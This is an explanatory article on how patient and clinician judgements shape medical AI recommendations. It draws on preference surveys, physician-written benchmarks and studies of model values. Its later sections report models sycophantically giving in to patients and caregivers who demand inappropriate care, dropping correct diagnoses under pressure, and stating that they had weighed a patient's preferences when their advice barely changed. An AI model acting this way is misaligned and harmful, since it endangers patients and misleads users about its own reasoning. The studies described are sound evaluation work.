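# Weighting patient-community and clinician judgements in medical recommendation AI

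## How patient and clinician judgements enter a medical AI system

A medical recommendation system is an AI system, now usually a large language model, that suggests a test, treatment or other course of action to a patient or clinician. Each suggestion depends on somebody's view of what good advice is. Clinicians have such views, and so do patient communities, made up of people who live with a condition, and often their carers, who share experience through forums, charities or advocacy groups. Where the two groups differ, whoever builds or buys the system has to decide how much each group's judgement counts, or leave this to chance.

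Patients and clinicians weigh the same facts differently when considering treatment for atrial fibrillation, the most common chronic heart rhythm disorder. The condition raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, lower that risk but raise the risk of severe bleeding. In *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001) asked 63 physicians who treated the condition and 61 patients in Nova Scotia, Canada, about this trade-off. The patients did not yet have atrial fibrillation but were at high risk of it because of a history of heart failure or heart attack.

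In face-to-face interviews with flip charts, each participant was told that of 100 untreated people, 12 would have a stroke over the next two years and three would have a severe bleed. The interviewer then asked them to suppose that warfarin, the usual anticoagulant of the time, would cut the strokes from 12 to four, and alternated between high and low numbers of bleeds until the participant's limit was clear. On average, patients would accept 17.4 extra severe bleeds per 100 people and physicians 10.3. For aspirin, which prevents fewer strokes (12 down to nine), the limits were 14.7 for patients and 6.7 for physicians. The interviewers also fixed severe bleeds on warfarin at five per 100 people and asked how many strokes the drug had to prevent to be worth it. Forty-five of the 61 patients would take it to prevent one stroke per 100 people, but only 24 of the 63 physicians would recommend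 it for that benefit.

The gap over bleeding is probably wider than the averages show, because the charts stopped at 22 extra bleeds and 35 patients were still accepting warfarin there. But the results call for caution, because one interviewer saw all the patients and another saw all the physicians, and no patient had ever had a stroke or a severe bleed. In a commentary printed alongside the study, Tom Fahey pointed out that people who have bled on warfarin report a lower quality of life. In the trial figures that the researchers used, warfarin prevented eight strokes per 100 people and caused two extra bleeds, which is well within the average limit of both groups. On those averages, the disagreement changes the advice only for people whose risk of bleeding is far above normal.

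Prescribing has since moved from warfarin towards newer anticoagulants, as Osasu, Cooper and Mitchell (2021) describe in *Patients’ and clinicians’ perceptions of oral anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation*. Patients and physicians still weighed the risks differently in *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, a choice experiment with 152 patients and 164 physicians. The patients treated a disabling stroke as 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull.

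An endorsement is a group member's judgement that a given recommendation is the right one in a given case. The endorsement score is the share of a group's panel that endorses the recommendation, from 0 to 1. In the Nova Scotia figures, for example, "start warfarin" scores 45/61, or 0.74, among patients and 24/63, or 0.38, among physicians when the drug prevents one stroke per 100 people and adds two severe bleeds. The community weight, λ, is the share of influence, from 0 to 1, given to the patient community's score; the clinicians' score receives the rest. The outcome depends only on the physicians' score at λ = 0 and only on the patients' score at λ = 1. In between, it depends on both scores and on the formula that combines them.

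A preference-sensitive decision is a choice between medically reasonable options that depends on how a person values the benefits and harms of each. Whether to take warfarin at those odds is such a decision. Both groups had the same numbers, so no further fact about strokes would have resolved their disagreement. By contrast, people's values do not affect whether warfarin interacts with another drug the patient takes.

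### Four parties

"What patients want" may refer to one person or to thousands, and "what doctors advise" is ambiguous in the same way. The individual patient is the person being treated, while the patient community is everyone who lives with the condition and shares what they have learned. The treating clinician knows details of the patient's case, such as kidney function, other drugs and recent falls. The clinical profession gives its judgement through guidelines, textbooks and journals, without knowing those details.

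The score of 0.74 in the example above is only a stand-in for a patient community's score. The researchers in Nova Scotia picked their 61 patients at random from a database of hospital discharges. These patients did not share a forum or charity, and they had not lived with atrial fibrillation. Members of an atrial fibrillation charity might have answered differently.

The distinction matters in practice because people within each group differ so much. Among both patients and physicians, the number of extra bleeds that individuals would accept ranged from one to 22. Knowing only that someone belongs to the patient community therefore gives little indication of where she falls in that range. A system can give a high weight to the judgements of other people with her condition without taking hers into account. Similarly, a panel of cardiologists may endorse a recommendation that her own doctor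 would reject after reading her notes.

Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, describe a consultation in which the participants are a patient, a clinician and an AI system whose interpretations the patient brings along. They present this as an emerging concern, not an established change. The patient and clinician they describe are individuals, and the patient community and the clinical profession are not participants. If the judgements of these groups enter the consultation at all, they do so through the AI system, because someone built them into it earlier.

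### Sources and ratings

Judgements first enter a medical AI system through the text it learns from. *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews how developers adapt language models to medicine. Its examples include PubMedBERT, trained from scratch on biomedical articles; MEDITRON-70B, a general model further trained on medical data from the PubMed database; and PMC-LLaMA, trained on biomedical publications and textbooks. Developers choose these sources, and researchers and clinicians wrote most of what is in them. General-purpose models start from a much wider body of text, which presumably includes some writing by patients, though no one deliberately set its share.

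People's demonstrations and ratings enter next. In instruction tuning, experts write example instructions and answers, and the system learns to answer in the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training steers the system towards answers that the second model scores highly. The people who judge the outputs therefore define what counts as a good answer. Ding and colleagues review work in which these people are mostly "human experts", and they call for professionals to take part at every stage of development. Patients appear in the review mostly as recipients of the output, such as advice on recovering from severe COVID-19 or explanations of drug interactions. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School thinks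 this stage matters more ethically than the training data, because here people teach a system whose perspective to put first.

### Scoring rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking answers a system has already given. If a developer compares two versions of a system and releases the one with the higher mark, the people who wrote the rubric have in effect chosen between them.

The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria that physicians wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the conversations span 26 specialties and 49 languages, and that the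 criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication quality, understanding of context and instruction following.

Each criterion carries points, from −10 to +10. A language model (GPT-4.1) marks every criterion as met or not met, and the points for the criteria an answer meets go into its score. In an invented example about warfarin, one criterion might add points for a warning about bleeding, and another might subtract points for telling the user to stop the drug without seeing a doctor. Someone has to decide whether the warning is worth three points or nine, which requires the same sort of weighing as the flip charts in Nova Scotia.

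*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 of the 262 physicians of whether a given answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the cases. The paper also reports OpenAI's own check of its grader, in which agreement was 55% to 75% between physicians and in the same range between GPT-4.1 and physicians.

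Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, while 81.8% was specific to the particular case. Graders disagreed more when information was missing. They split 28.0% of the time on questions that physicians had earlier tagged as ambiguous or short of context. On questions tagged only for real medical uncertainty, they split 13.4% of the time, about the same as on questions with no uncertainty (13.2%). These tags explain only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement still has no known cause. The data also provide only coarse endorsement scores, because just two physicians graded 94% of cases and two grades can only produce a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

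According to OpenAI's description, patients had no comparable part in HealthBench. Laypeople appear as simulated users in some of the conversations, which OpenAI produced partly by synthetic generation and partly by having people try to get the models to make mistakes. Physicians wrote the criteria and checked the marking, so the data can show how often physicians agree with each other but not whether a patient would agree with them.

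The 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, moves further towards clinicians, since it tests answers to questions that clinicians ask. It contains 525 cases, each with its own physician-developed rubric (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026, *InclusionMed*). Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases, according to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*. OpenAI says that its model beats human physicians on this test, where other physicians set the scoring standard (Becker's, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*).

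The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. The InclusionMed Collaboration screened 388 candidate benchmarks for an index of medical AI, kept four, and added one of its own. None of the five falls into the category it had reserved for the needs of patients and the public. This may be partly because one screening test checked for reference standards with a sound medical or professional basis, a description that fits a physicians' rubric more readily than a patients' one. Clinicians also reviewed all 102 criteria in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), even though it covers agents that deal directly with patients.

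*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) tested health chatbots on material that included questions in Hindi, Malayalam and Kannada. Researchers asked interviewees to describe an ideal and ethical health chatbot, mark "green flags" and "red flags" in possible answers to sample questions, and suggest example questions from their communities. Language models then graded the chatbots' answers on four criteria in a standard prompt.

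### Instructions and the user's own words

A finished system still receives standing instructions with every question. The hospital, insurer or software company that deploys the system usually writes them, and the person asking may never see them. Kohane gives an example of how instructions can change the advice. A boy is short for his age and has low growth hormone levels, with no clear cause. When a researcher told GPT-4 to assess him as a paediatric endocrinologist would, it recommended growth hormone. When told to act as a health insurer's representative, it gave a scientifically grounded rationale for refusing the treatment. This single case, from a talk, shows that a change of role can be enough to reverse the advice, but not how often that happens.

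Finally, individual patients contribute their judgements directly when they use the system. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, had 25 patients keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks and then interviewed them. The patients used the systems to understand medical jargon, prepare for talking to clinicians, and negotiate decisions with them. Xie and colleagues describe some systems that also draw on wearable devices and health records, if the user chooses to connect them. They warn that imprecise questions and missing context lead to poor answers. Users can also leave out their values. A system can weigh a woman's statement that she dreads a stroke more than anything, but if she asks only whether she should take warfarin, the answer has to rest on the priorities already set by the sources, ratings, rubrics and instructions. Researchers have begun to measure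 those priorities.

Many people now ask AI such questions. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. An earlier KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so in the past year. That is oddly close to the monthly figure, which suggests that the answers depend a good deal on the wording of the question. A Pew Research Center survey, cited by PBS, found a lower share, with about two in ten getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Borgohain and Mariathas quote OpenAI's own figure of more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about health.

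The May poll also found that 31% of adults use social media for health information at least monthly. Among all adults who use it for that purpose, however rarely, 36% said a major reason was to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences.

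## Finding out whose judgements a system already follows

Even when nobody has tuned a system towards patients or clinicians, its recommendations reflect some people's priorities more than others'. Its default value profile is the set of priorities its recommendations show when it has no instructions about what to prioritise. Suppose a hospital decides to give patients' endorsement a weight of 0.4 in advice on anticoagulants and adjusts its chatbot to match. If the chatbot already recommended warfarin whenever the drug would prevent one stroke per 100 people, as most of the Nova Scotia patients would have wanted, the adjustment may move the advice towards the physicians while the hospital believes it is giving patients more say. The hospital can rule this out only by measuring the default profile before the change. It will also need that measurement for comparison when the company behind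 the chatbot replaces the underlying model.

Asking a system what it values is not enough, because its choices may not match its answer. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that found this mismatch in language models and a survey that found a similar one among physicians. They therefore infer priorities from decisions, much as the interviewers in Nova Scotia inferred each person's limit from the treatments that person would accept.

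### Inferring priorities from choices

Their instrument, ValuePrism, consists of 50 short clinical cases and a statistical method. Each case ends with a choice between two medically reasonable recommendations. The choice requires trade-offs among four values of medical ethics: autonomy (letting patients decide), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (being fair to this patient and to everyone else). In one case, a psychiatric emergency, holding the patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

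A language model, GPT-5.2, drafted the cases from published ones, and physicians did most of the filtering. They rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. Two physicians approved each of the remaining 50, the second without knowing the first one's verdict. Twenty-five other physicians, all licensed, then answered the 50 cases in an online survey. Twelve language models answered each case ten times in the role of an experienced physician, at a setting that lets answers vary between runs.

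To turn these choices into priorities, the researchers scored both options on each value: +1 if the option promotes it, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's scores from the first's gives four differences (Δ), each between −2 and +2. A logistic regression then finds the four weights (w) that best predict how often a physician or model picks the first option:

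log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J

Here p is the probability of picking the first option, and the letters stand for the four values. In an invented case, a frail patient wants to leave hospital. Going home promotes autonomy (+1) and violates nonmaleficence (−1). Staying violates autonomy (−1) and is neutral on nonmaleficence (0). Subtracting the scores for staying from those for going home gives +2 for autonomy and −1 for nonmaleficence. With a weight of 0.6 on autonomy and 0.4 on nonmaleficence, the right-hand side is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which means recommending home 69% of the time.

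Finally, the method converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%. It divides each weight by a constant, 0.262, takes the exponential of each result, and divides each exponential by the sum of all four. The researchers chose the constant by testing the method on 500 simulated decision-makers whose priorities they had set. The conversion magnifies small differences in weight, so a value with a 40% share does not win twice as often as one with a 20% share. A lead of 0.18 in weight gives one value twice the share of another, but if an option gains one step on the first value and loses one on the second, that lead raises the chance of picking it only from 50% to about 55%.

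The physicians disagreed a lot. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.244, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had an endorsement score above 0.7.

Each model, by contrast, usually gave the same answer when asked again. For the typical model, at least nine of the ten answers matched in 82% of the cases. Its answers did not vary more where the physicians were split, and the average correlation between model variation and physician disagreement was −0.005. If 14 of the 25 physicians would recommend one option and 11 the other, a model will probably recommend the same option nearly every time. A patient may hear the other view from another doctor, but probably not by asking the same chatbot again, unless the developer has designed it to show both.

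The models' explanations do not reveal whose judgements a model follows. The explanations mentioned most of the values on both sides of a case (0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the models still gave their usual recommendation. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one option, so that instruction did not cause the consistency. Rewording the value-laden sentences in a case changed fewer than 9% of recommendations, compared with 3% when the researchers ran the same case again. Reversing the ethical content of those sentences changed 23%, so the content had some effect, but most recommendations stayed the same.

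Autonomy had a 43.7% share in the physicians' pooled choices, compared with the 25% it would have if all four values counted equally. Eight of the 12 models had profiles no further from the pooled profile than those of most individual physicians, and Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were the closest. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, were further from it than 95% of the physicians and gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%. Every case states what the patient or the patient's representative wants, so a low share for autonomy means that those wishes had little influence on the recommendation.

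These shares depend on the scores given to the options, and physicians disagreed about those too. When eight physicians rescored the cases, they agreed with one another 59% of the time and with the original scores 70% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether an option affected a value at all. With the new scores, the order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed largely the same, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest away. But the top-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only two. The finding that some models decide differently from the physicians is therefore better supported than the exact percentage for autonomy.

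The physicians were a convenience sample from the United States, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and each worked unpaid for about an hour. OpenAI funded part of the research. There is no sign that this biased the results towards the company's model, which was one of the four outliers, though that model also drafted the cases. OpenAI and xAI have since released newer models, and a profile measured on one version may not hold for the next.

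The study's main gap for setting a community weight is that it had no patient panel. Autonomy is not a substitute, because it concerns the wishes of the single patient in the case. Many others with her condition might think she is making a mistake and, for example, urge her to accept a treatment she wants to refuse. A panel of patients could answer the same 50 cases, which would give each option two endorsement scores. Only the cases where patients and physicians favoured different options would show which group a model tends to side with.

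*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) found less difference between models. Five models each answered 60 yes-or-no dilemmas three times. Pairs of models gave the same answer in 79.0% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.55. The share of "yes" answers ranged from 16.7% to 44.4%, but the low figure came from Llama-3-8B, a small model, and the other four did not differ significantly from one another. The dilemmas were very short, with a median of 18 words, and not all of them were about treatment. No physicians or patients answered them for comparison, so the study cannot show whose judgement any model shares. It does confirm that models are consistent, since each gave the same answer in all three runs for at least 85% of the dilemmas.

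### When a patient states a preference

A default matters less if the system departs from it once a patient says what she wants. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this in a small pilot using two cases from notes on people covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu wrote 13 endings for each case. Twelve contained a preference, such as valuing quality of life over length of life or the reverse, and the thirteenth said that the patient had stated none.

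Four models each answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials, and rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4.0 in the heart case and 3.0 in the cancer case, so a single figure may not describe a model's default in every specialty. Basu intended such figures for labels that would show users a system's values.

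In all 96 trials with a stated preference, the models reported that they had acknowledged it, but their ratings moved much less than this suggests. The average shift ranged from 0.13 of the four-point maximum for Gemini 3 Pro (about 0.5 points) to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1 (about 1.1 points). The text of the paper also gives the shift as "3% to 7%" of the maximum, which conflicts with the 13% to 27% given by its own index. The lower percentages look like the result of dividing by four twice, so the index is the figure to use.

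The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. For eight of the 12 preferences, Basu specified beforehand which way the advice should move. DeepSeek-R1's advice moved that way every time, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro's 62.5%. Statements about risk or quality of life moved the ratings most. Statements about how much the patient wanted to decide for herself moved them least, though such statements don't obviously call for more or less aggressive treatment.

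Basu then tried six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. The model had to:

- list the patient's values before reasoning;
- score every treatment option against several criteria;
- explain how its advice would differ under the opposite values;
- study worked examples;
- submit its answer to a second pass by an "ethics auditor"; or
- disclose its own default before and after reading the preference.

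Scoring the options and disclosing the default each raised the share of shifts in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, and the average shift from 0.167 to 0.229. Listing the values first reduced the average shift slightly, to 0.146. None of the six effects was statistically significant.

The pilot cannot settle how responsive these models are to patients' preferences. It used two cases and one run per version, and nobody checked the models' ratings of their own advice. It also had no standard for how much each preference should change the advice, and a patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever she values. But the pilot gives buyers good reason not to accept "I have taken your preferences into account" as evidence that a model has done so. The models wrote some version of that every time, even when the advice didn't change or changed in the wrong direction.

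### When the speaker changes

A system may also give different advice depending on who seems to be asking. Yu, Healey and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2024). According to Basu, they prompted a language model to take different stakeholders' perspectives on the same clinical scenario, and the model's assessments of risk and benefit diverged. Kohane, whose growth hormone example works in the same way, co-wrote the article.

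In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) have since examined the question on a much larger scale, for mental health. They wrote 19 cases in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. Each version ended with one of five questions, either an open one ("What would you recommend?") or one about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. The team put every combination to 41 models three times and collected 35,055 answers. Another model extracted the treatments recommended in each answer, and it agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

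The models advised consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to caregivers and patients. All 41 models showed this difference, which is reasonable because clinicians are themselves professionals.

The recommended treatments also changed with who was asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked the open question, models recommended it to 92% of clinicians, 36% of caregivers and 18% of patients. Twenty-five of the 41 models recommended it to the clinician in all three runs and to the patient in none. The gap was much smaller when the question was specifically about medication, with models recommending it to 91% of clinicians, 83% of caregivers and 79% of patients.

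Part of the gap may arise because the diagnosis is less clear from the patient's version, rather than because a patient is speaking. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, while the caregiver's named it in six and the patient's in seven. The patients also wrote in a casual style with spelling mistakes.

Uncertainty cannot fully explain the results for lisdexamfetamine, though. In a second part of the study, 29 models rated a full list of drugs for the same cases, from −3 (clearly wrong) to +3 (excellent). Twenty of them gave lisdexamfetamine an average of +2.2 in the patient's version, although they had never recommended it to the patient in answer to the open question and did not mention it unless asked about medication.

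There are arguments for such caution. Lisdexamfetamine is a stimulant and carries significant risks in bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, and a chatbot may not be able to distinguish these conditions using only what a patient types. Flathers and colleagues take no position on whether advice should differ by speaker. But a preference-sensitive decision requires at least two options, and a patient who hears of only one cannot weigh them, however carefully the developer has set the community weight.

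### When somebody presses for the wrong answer

Users also argue with the system, and if it gives way, their judgement decides the recommendation in that conversation, regardless of the weights its developer chose. Researchers have tested this with clinicians, patients and caregivers.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 diagnostic cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model first worked through a case alone. It then saw the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and was told to do its own analysis anyway. The expert version of the list included the correct diagnosis, while the misleading version left it out and included some next steps that could have harmed the patient.

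The expert's notes raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this was probably copying, because the correct diagnosis was on the list the model was given. The misleading notes lowered the share by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the worst affected. The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Over 20 runs per case, the average model repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal next steps at least once, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs.

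In another experiment, the researchers argued with the models about the diagnosis. GPT-4o, an older model, accepted every valid correction from the clinician, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis 97.0% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning on gave up a correct diagnosis only 5.6% to 7.3% of the time, but it accepted only about 27% of valid corrections. A model chosen for resisting bad arguments may therefore also reject good ones.

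When the clinician's notes began with an admission of uncertainty, the three models tested regained the diagnostic accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. They also repeated fewer harmful suggestions, although GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous ones.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to pressure from patients in simulated emergency department visits. One model played a patient who insisted on something that guidelines advise against: opioids for recent back pain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a migraine-type headache with no warning signs. Nineteen models, including the one that played the patient, each played the doctor, with the relevant guideline in their instructions. The patient repeated the request over ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as fear, anecdotes or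 references to supposed research.

Across 1,425 conversations, the models gave in at rates from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini) to 100% (Mistral Medium 3.1). Overall, models agreed to 44.0% of demands for a scan, 37.9% of those for antibiotics and 27.2% of those for opioids. GPT-5 never gave in on opioids or antibiotics but ordered the scan 52% of the time. Rates varied little by tactic, from 35.1% to 39.3%. Three models judged whether the doctor had given in, and two physicians who read 95 of the conversations almost always agreed with them.

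In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues studied how models advise people who ask on behalf of someone else. Their 450 cases, drawn from clinical guidelines and reference works, cover older adults, children and animals. Each has an appropriate course of action and an inferior one. A model played the caregiver for up to five turns, either asking neutral follow-up questions or favouring the inferior option. The advising models were not given the guideline, unlike the doctors in the emergency simulation.

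Neutral follow-up alone led models to give inappropriate advice in 3.9% to 40.8% of the cases they had first answered appropriately, depending on the model. A stated preference for the inferior option raised that rate by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points. Most of the inappropriate advice came after the first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice in 7.1% of these cases after one turn, 42.0% after two and 70.2% after five. An earlier model in the same line had never given in to the emergency patients, so a good result on one such test is weak evidence of a good result on another.

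The automated grading probably exaggerates the problem. Two medical trainees read 60 of the conversations with older adults' and children's caregivers. Where both kinds of conversation could be compared, the trainees' ratings showed that the preference increased inappropriate advice by 20.0 and 16.7 points, while the grading model's ratings showed an increase of 46.7 points.

For 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers also had the patient express the same inferior preference. This added 35.4 points, compared with 33.4 when the patient's adult child expressed it, a difference well within the margin of error. The models gave a relative's wish about as much influence as the patient's own, and they seldom checked whether the two matched. When the caregiver wanted the inferior option, the models asked about the patient's preferences, or suggested finding out, in 12.6% of the answers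 where their advice first became inappropriate. Where the advice was still appropriate after five turns, they did so in 17.5% of the final answers. In the children's cases, an extra instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. It reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of inappropriate advice from 40.1% to 32.4% when the caregiver combined the inferior preference with a particular manner, such as distress or appeals to authority.

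### Telling a value from an error

A change in advice after a patient speaks counts as a success in Basu's pilot and as a failure in the emergency simulation. Both can be right, because a patient may be stating a preference or making a factual claim. If a woman says she dreads a stroke more than a bleed, the system's advice on warfarin should reflect that preference, which it could not have known before she spoke. The system should correct a man who says that warfarin cannot cause bleeding, and his claim should not affect its recommendation.

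A single measure of responsiveness cannot separate a model's responses to a person's values from its responses to their false claims. It can make a model that agrees with everyone look attentive to patients' values, or one that never changes its advice look safe. Testers therefore need to measure how far, and in which direction, the advice changes when a person states a value, and separately how often it changes when the same person states a falsehood. The size of the first change should be substantial in preference-sensitive decisions, and the frequency of the second should be close to zero in all decisions.

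Some requests involve both facts and values. The patient who demands a CT scan because she fears a brain tumour probably overestimates the chance of having one, but her fear is real. The case against the scan also rests partly on values, since someone has to weigh radiation, false alarms and cost against reassurance. This may be one reason the models gave in to that request more often than to demands for opioids, although Peng and colleagues suggest it is because the harms of a scan are less immediate and less vivid. A good answer would correct her estimate, take her fear seriously and still decline the scan if the benefit is negligible.

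Practical obstacles are similar. In the caregiver study, inappropriate advice was most common when the caregiver stated the inferior preference and also appealed to what was manageable at home. For GPT-5.6 Sol the rate was 65.2%, against 33.9% for the preference alone. Some of the caregivers' claims, if true, would be facts about the case that the guideline had not allowed for. A daughter who cannot lift her father needs a plan she can carry out, and her objection is not a medical error. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that such concerns can be legitimate, and their grading accepts established alternatives to the recommended care. But one of their measures counts an answer as agreeing with the inferior option whether it recommends that option or merely permits it. The difference matters when an older person is able to decide for himself, because a doctor can advise home oxygen, explain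 what refusing it would mean and then accept the refusal.

A hospital could test for the distinction with matched versions of its own cases. The medical facts, including the diagnosis, would be worded identically in every version to avoid the confusion in the mental health audit. Only the speaker would vary, along with whether that person adds a value, a false claim or nothing. Running each version several times would separate real shifts from chance, and continuing the conversation for several turns would catch a system that holds firm at first and then gives way. Clinicians can judge whether a claim is false and whether the advice is still medically reasonable. People who live with the condition should also help judge whether the advice has changed enough to respect a stated value.

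## Why clinicians' endorsement should count, and where it falls short

A hospital that knows its system's default value profile still has to decide how much clinicians' endorsement should count. Four arguments favour giving it a lot of weight: clinicians know the evidence, they notice dangerous advice that other readers miss, they answer for the harm they cause, and patients often want them involved. These arguments are independent and justify different kinds of influence, and not all of them justify giving the community a low weight.

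### Knowing the evidence

A cardiologist has read the trials of anticoagulants, or at least the guidelines that summarise them, and has prescribed the drugs to many people. She has seen some of them bleed and others do well, while most patients know one case in detail. Her endorsement is therefore better evidence than theirs of how likely a drug is to prevent a stroke.

Clinicians who see similar patients often give different advice, which suggests that their advice doesn't come only from shared evidence. *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, a review of decades of work on regional differences, describes the first comparison of small areas of Vermont. The researchers expected to find widespread undertreatment, but found that rates of surgery, hospital admission and spending per person varied greatly, even though the state was small and its population fairly uniform. The differences seemed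 to come from doctors' uncertainty about when to use a service, which no trials had settled, rather than from patients' needs.

Cutler and colleagues (2019) studied why spending by Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, differs between regions. As *End-of-life cohorts from the Dartmouth Institute* describes, they surveyed patients and physicians, asked the physicians how they would manage elderly patients in written cases, and linked the answers to insurance claims. Physicians' beliefs about treatment explained the regional differences better than patients' preferences did. The same review covers a 2018 study by Kelley and colleagues, who followed seriously ill patients for a year. Among those at the highest risk of dying, living in a high-spending region was one of the strongest predictors of cost, regardless of the patient's health.

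The Dartmouth review limits its claim about physicians' preferences to decisions where the evidence does not clearly favour one treatment. But many of the decisions on which patients and clinicians disagree are of this kind. If 90% of the cardiologists in one city endorse a recommendation, the score of 0.9 may reflect trial evidence or local habits. A second panel from another region would help distinguish between the two.

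Clinicians can also agree with one another and still neglect the advice that would do the most good. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) measured whether models agree with physicians and, separately, how much the models' choices would lengthen patients' lives. They used a 2017 survey of 137 primary-care physicians about two invented patients, both smokers with obesity and high blood pressure. The physicians rated how likely they were to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on exercise, in a 40-minute visit and in the last five minutes of a shorter one. The survey's designers had estimated how many years of life each service would add for each patient. Seven language models then took the same survey, each playing 137 physicians with backgrounds similar to those of the real ones.

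The models' rankings closely followed the physicians', with an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order, but a developer who looked only at the correlation would miss two problems. The models matched the physicians in 94% of comparisons where the physicians largely agreed with one another, but in only 21% where they were split. The physicians also gave lifestyle advice less attention than its estimated benefit justified, and the models gave it even less. In the short visits, 38% of the physicians but only 8.8% of the simulated physicians gave high priority to diet, exercise or weight loss.

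One model did better than the physicians on estimated life-years per service chosen in the first patient's long visit, and four did better in each of the other three scenarios. However, this measure favours short lists. In an example from the researchers' instructions, five services would add 0.80, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10 years. Choosing the best four instead of the best two lowers the average from 0.55 to 0.40 years but raises the total from 1.10 to 1.60. The physicians and models that chose fewer services had higher averages, so the result does not show that patients would live longer on the models' advice. When the models revised the physicians' ratings, only 11% of the combinations of model, instructions and scenario produced a significant improvement.

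The study used only two hypothetical patients, and the physicians' answers predate the models' by eight years. But it shows why agreement with clinicians is an incomplete test of a recommendation system. Estimated life-years are also an incomplete test, since they leave out everything a patient cares about except living longer.

### Noticing dangerous advice

People without medical training may find bad advice convincing. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that members of the public had put to doctors on HealthTap, an online health platform. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as highly accurate, and the researchers classed the other 44% as low in accuracy.

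Three hundred people recruited online took part in three experiments. In the second, which measured trust, 96 participants each imagined being the patient and read ten questions, with one answer per question. They did not know whether a doctor or the AI had written each answer.

| Source of the answer | Trustworthy (1 to 5) | Judged valid | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% | 4.00 |
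| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% | 3.68 |

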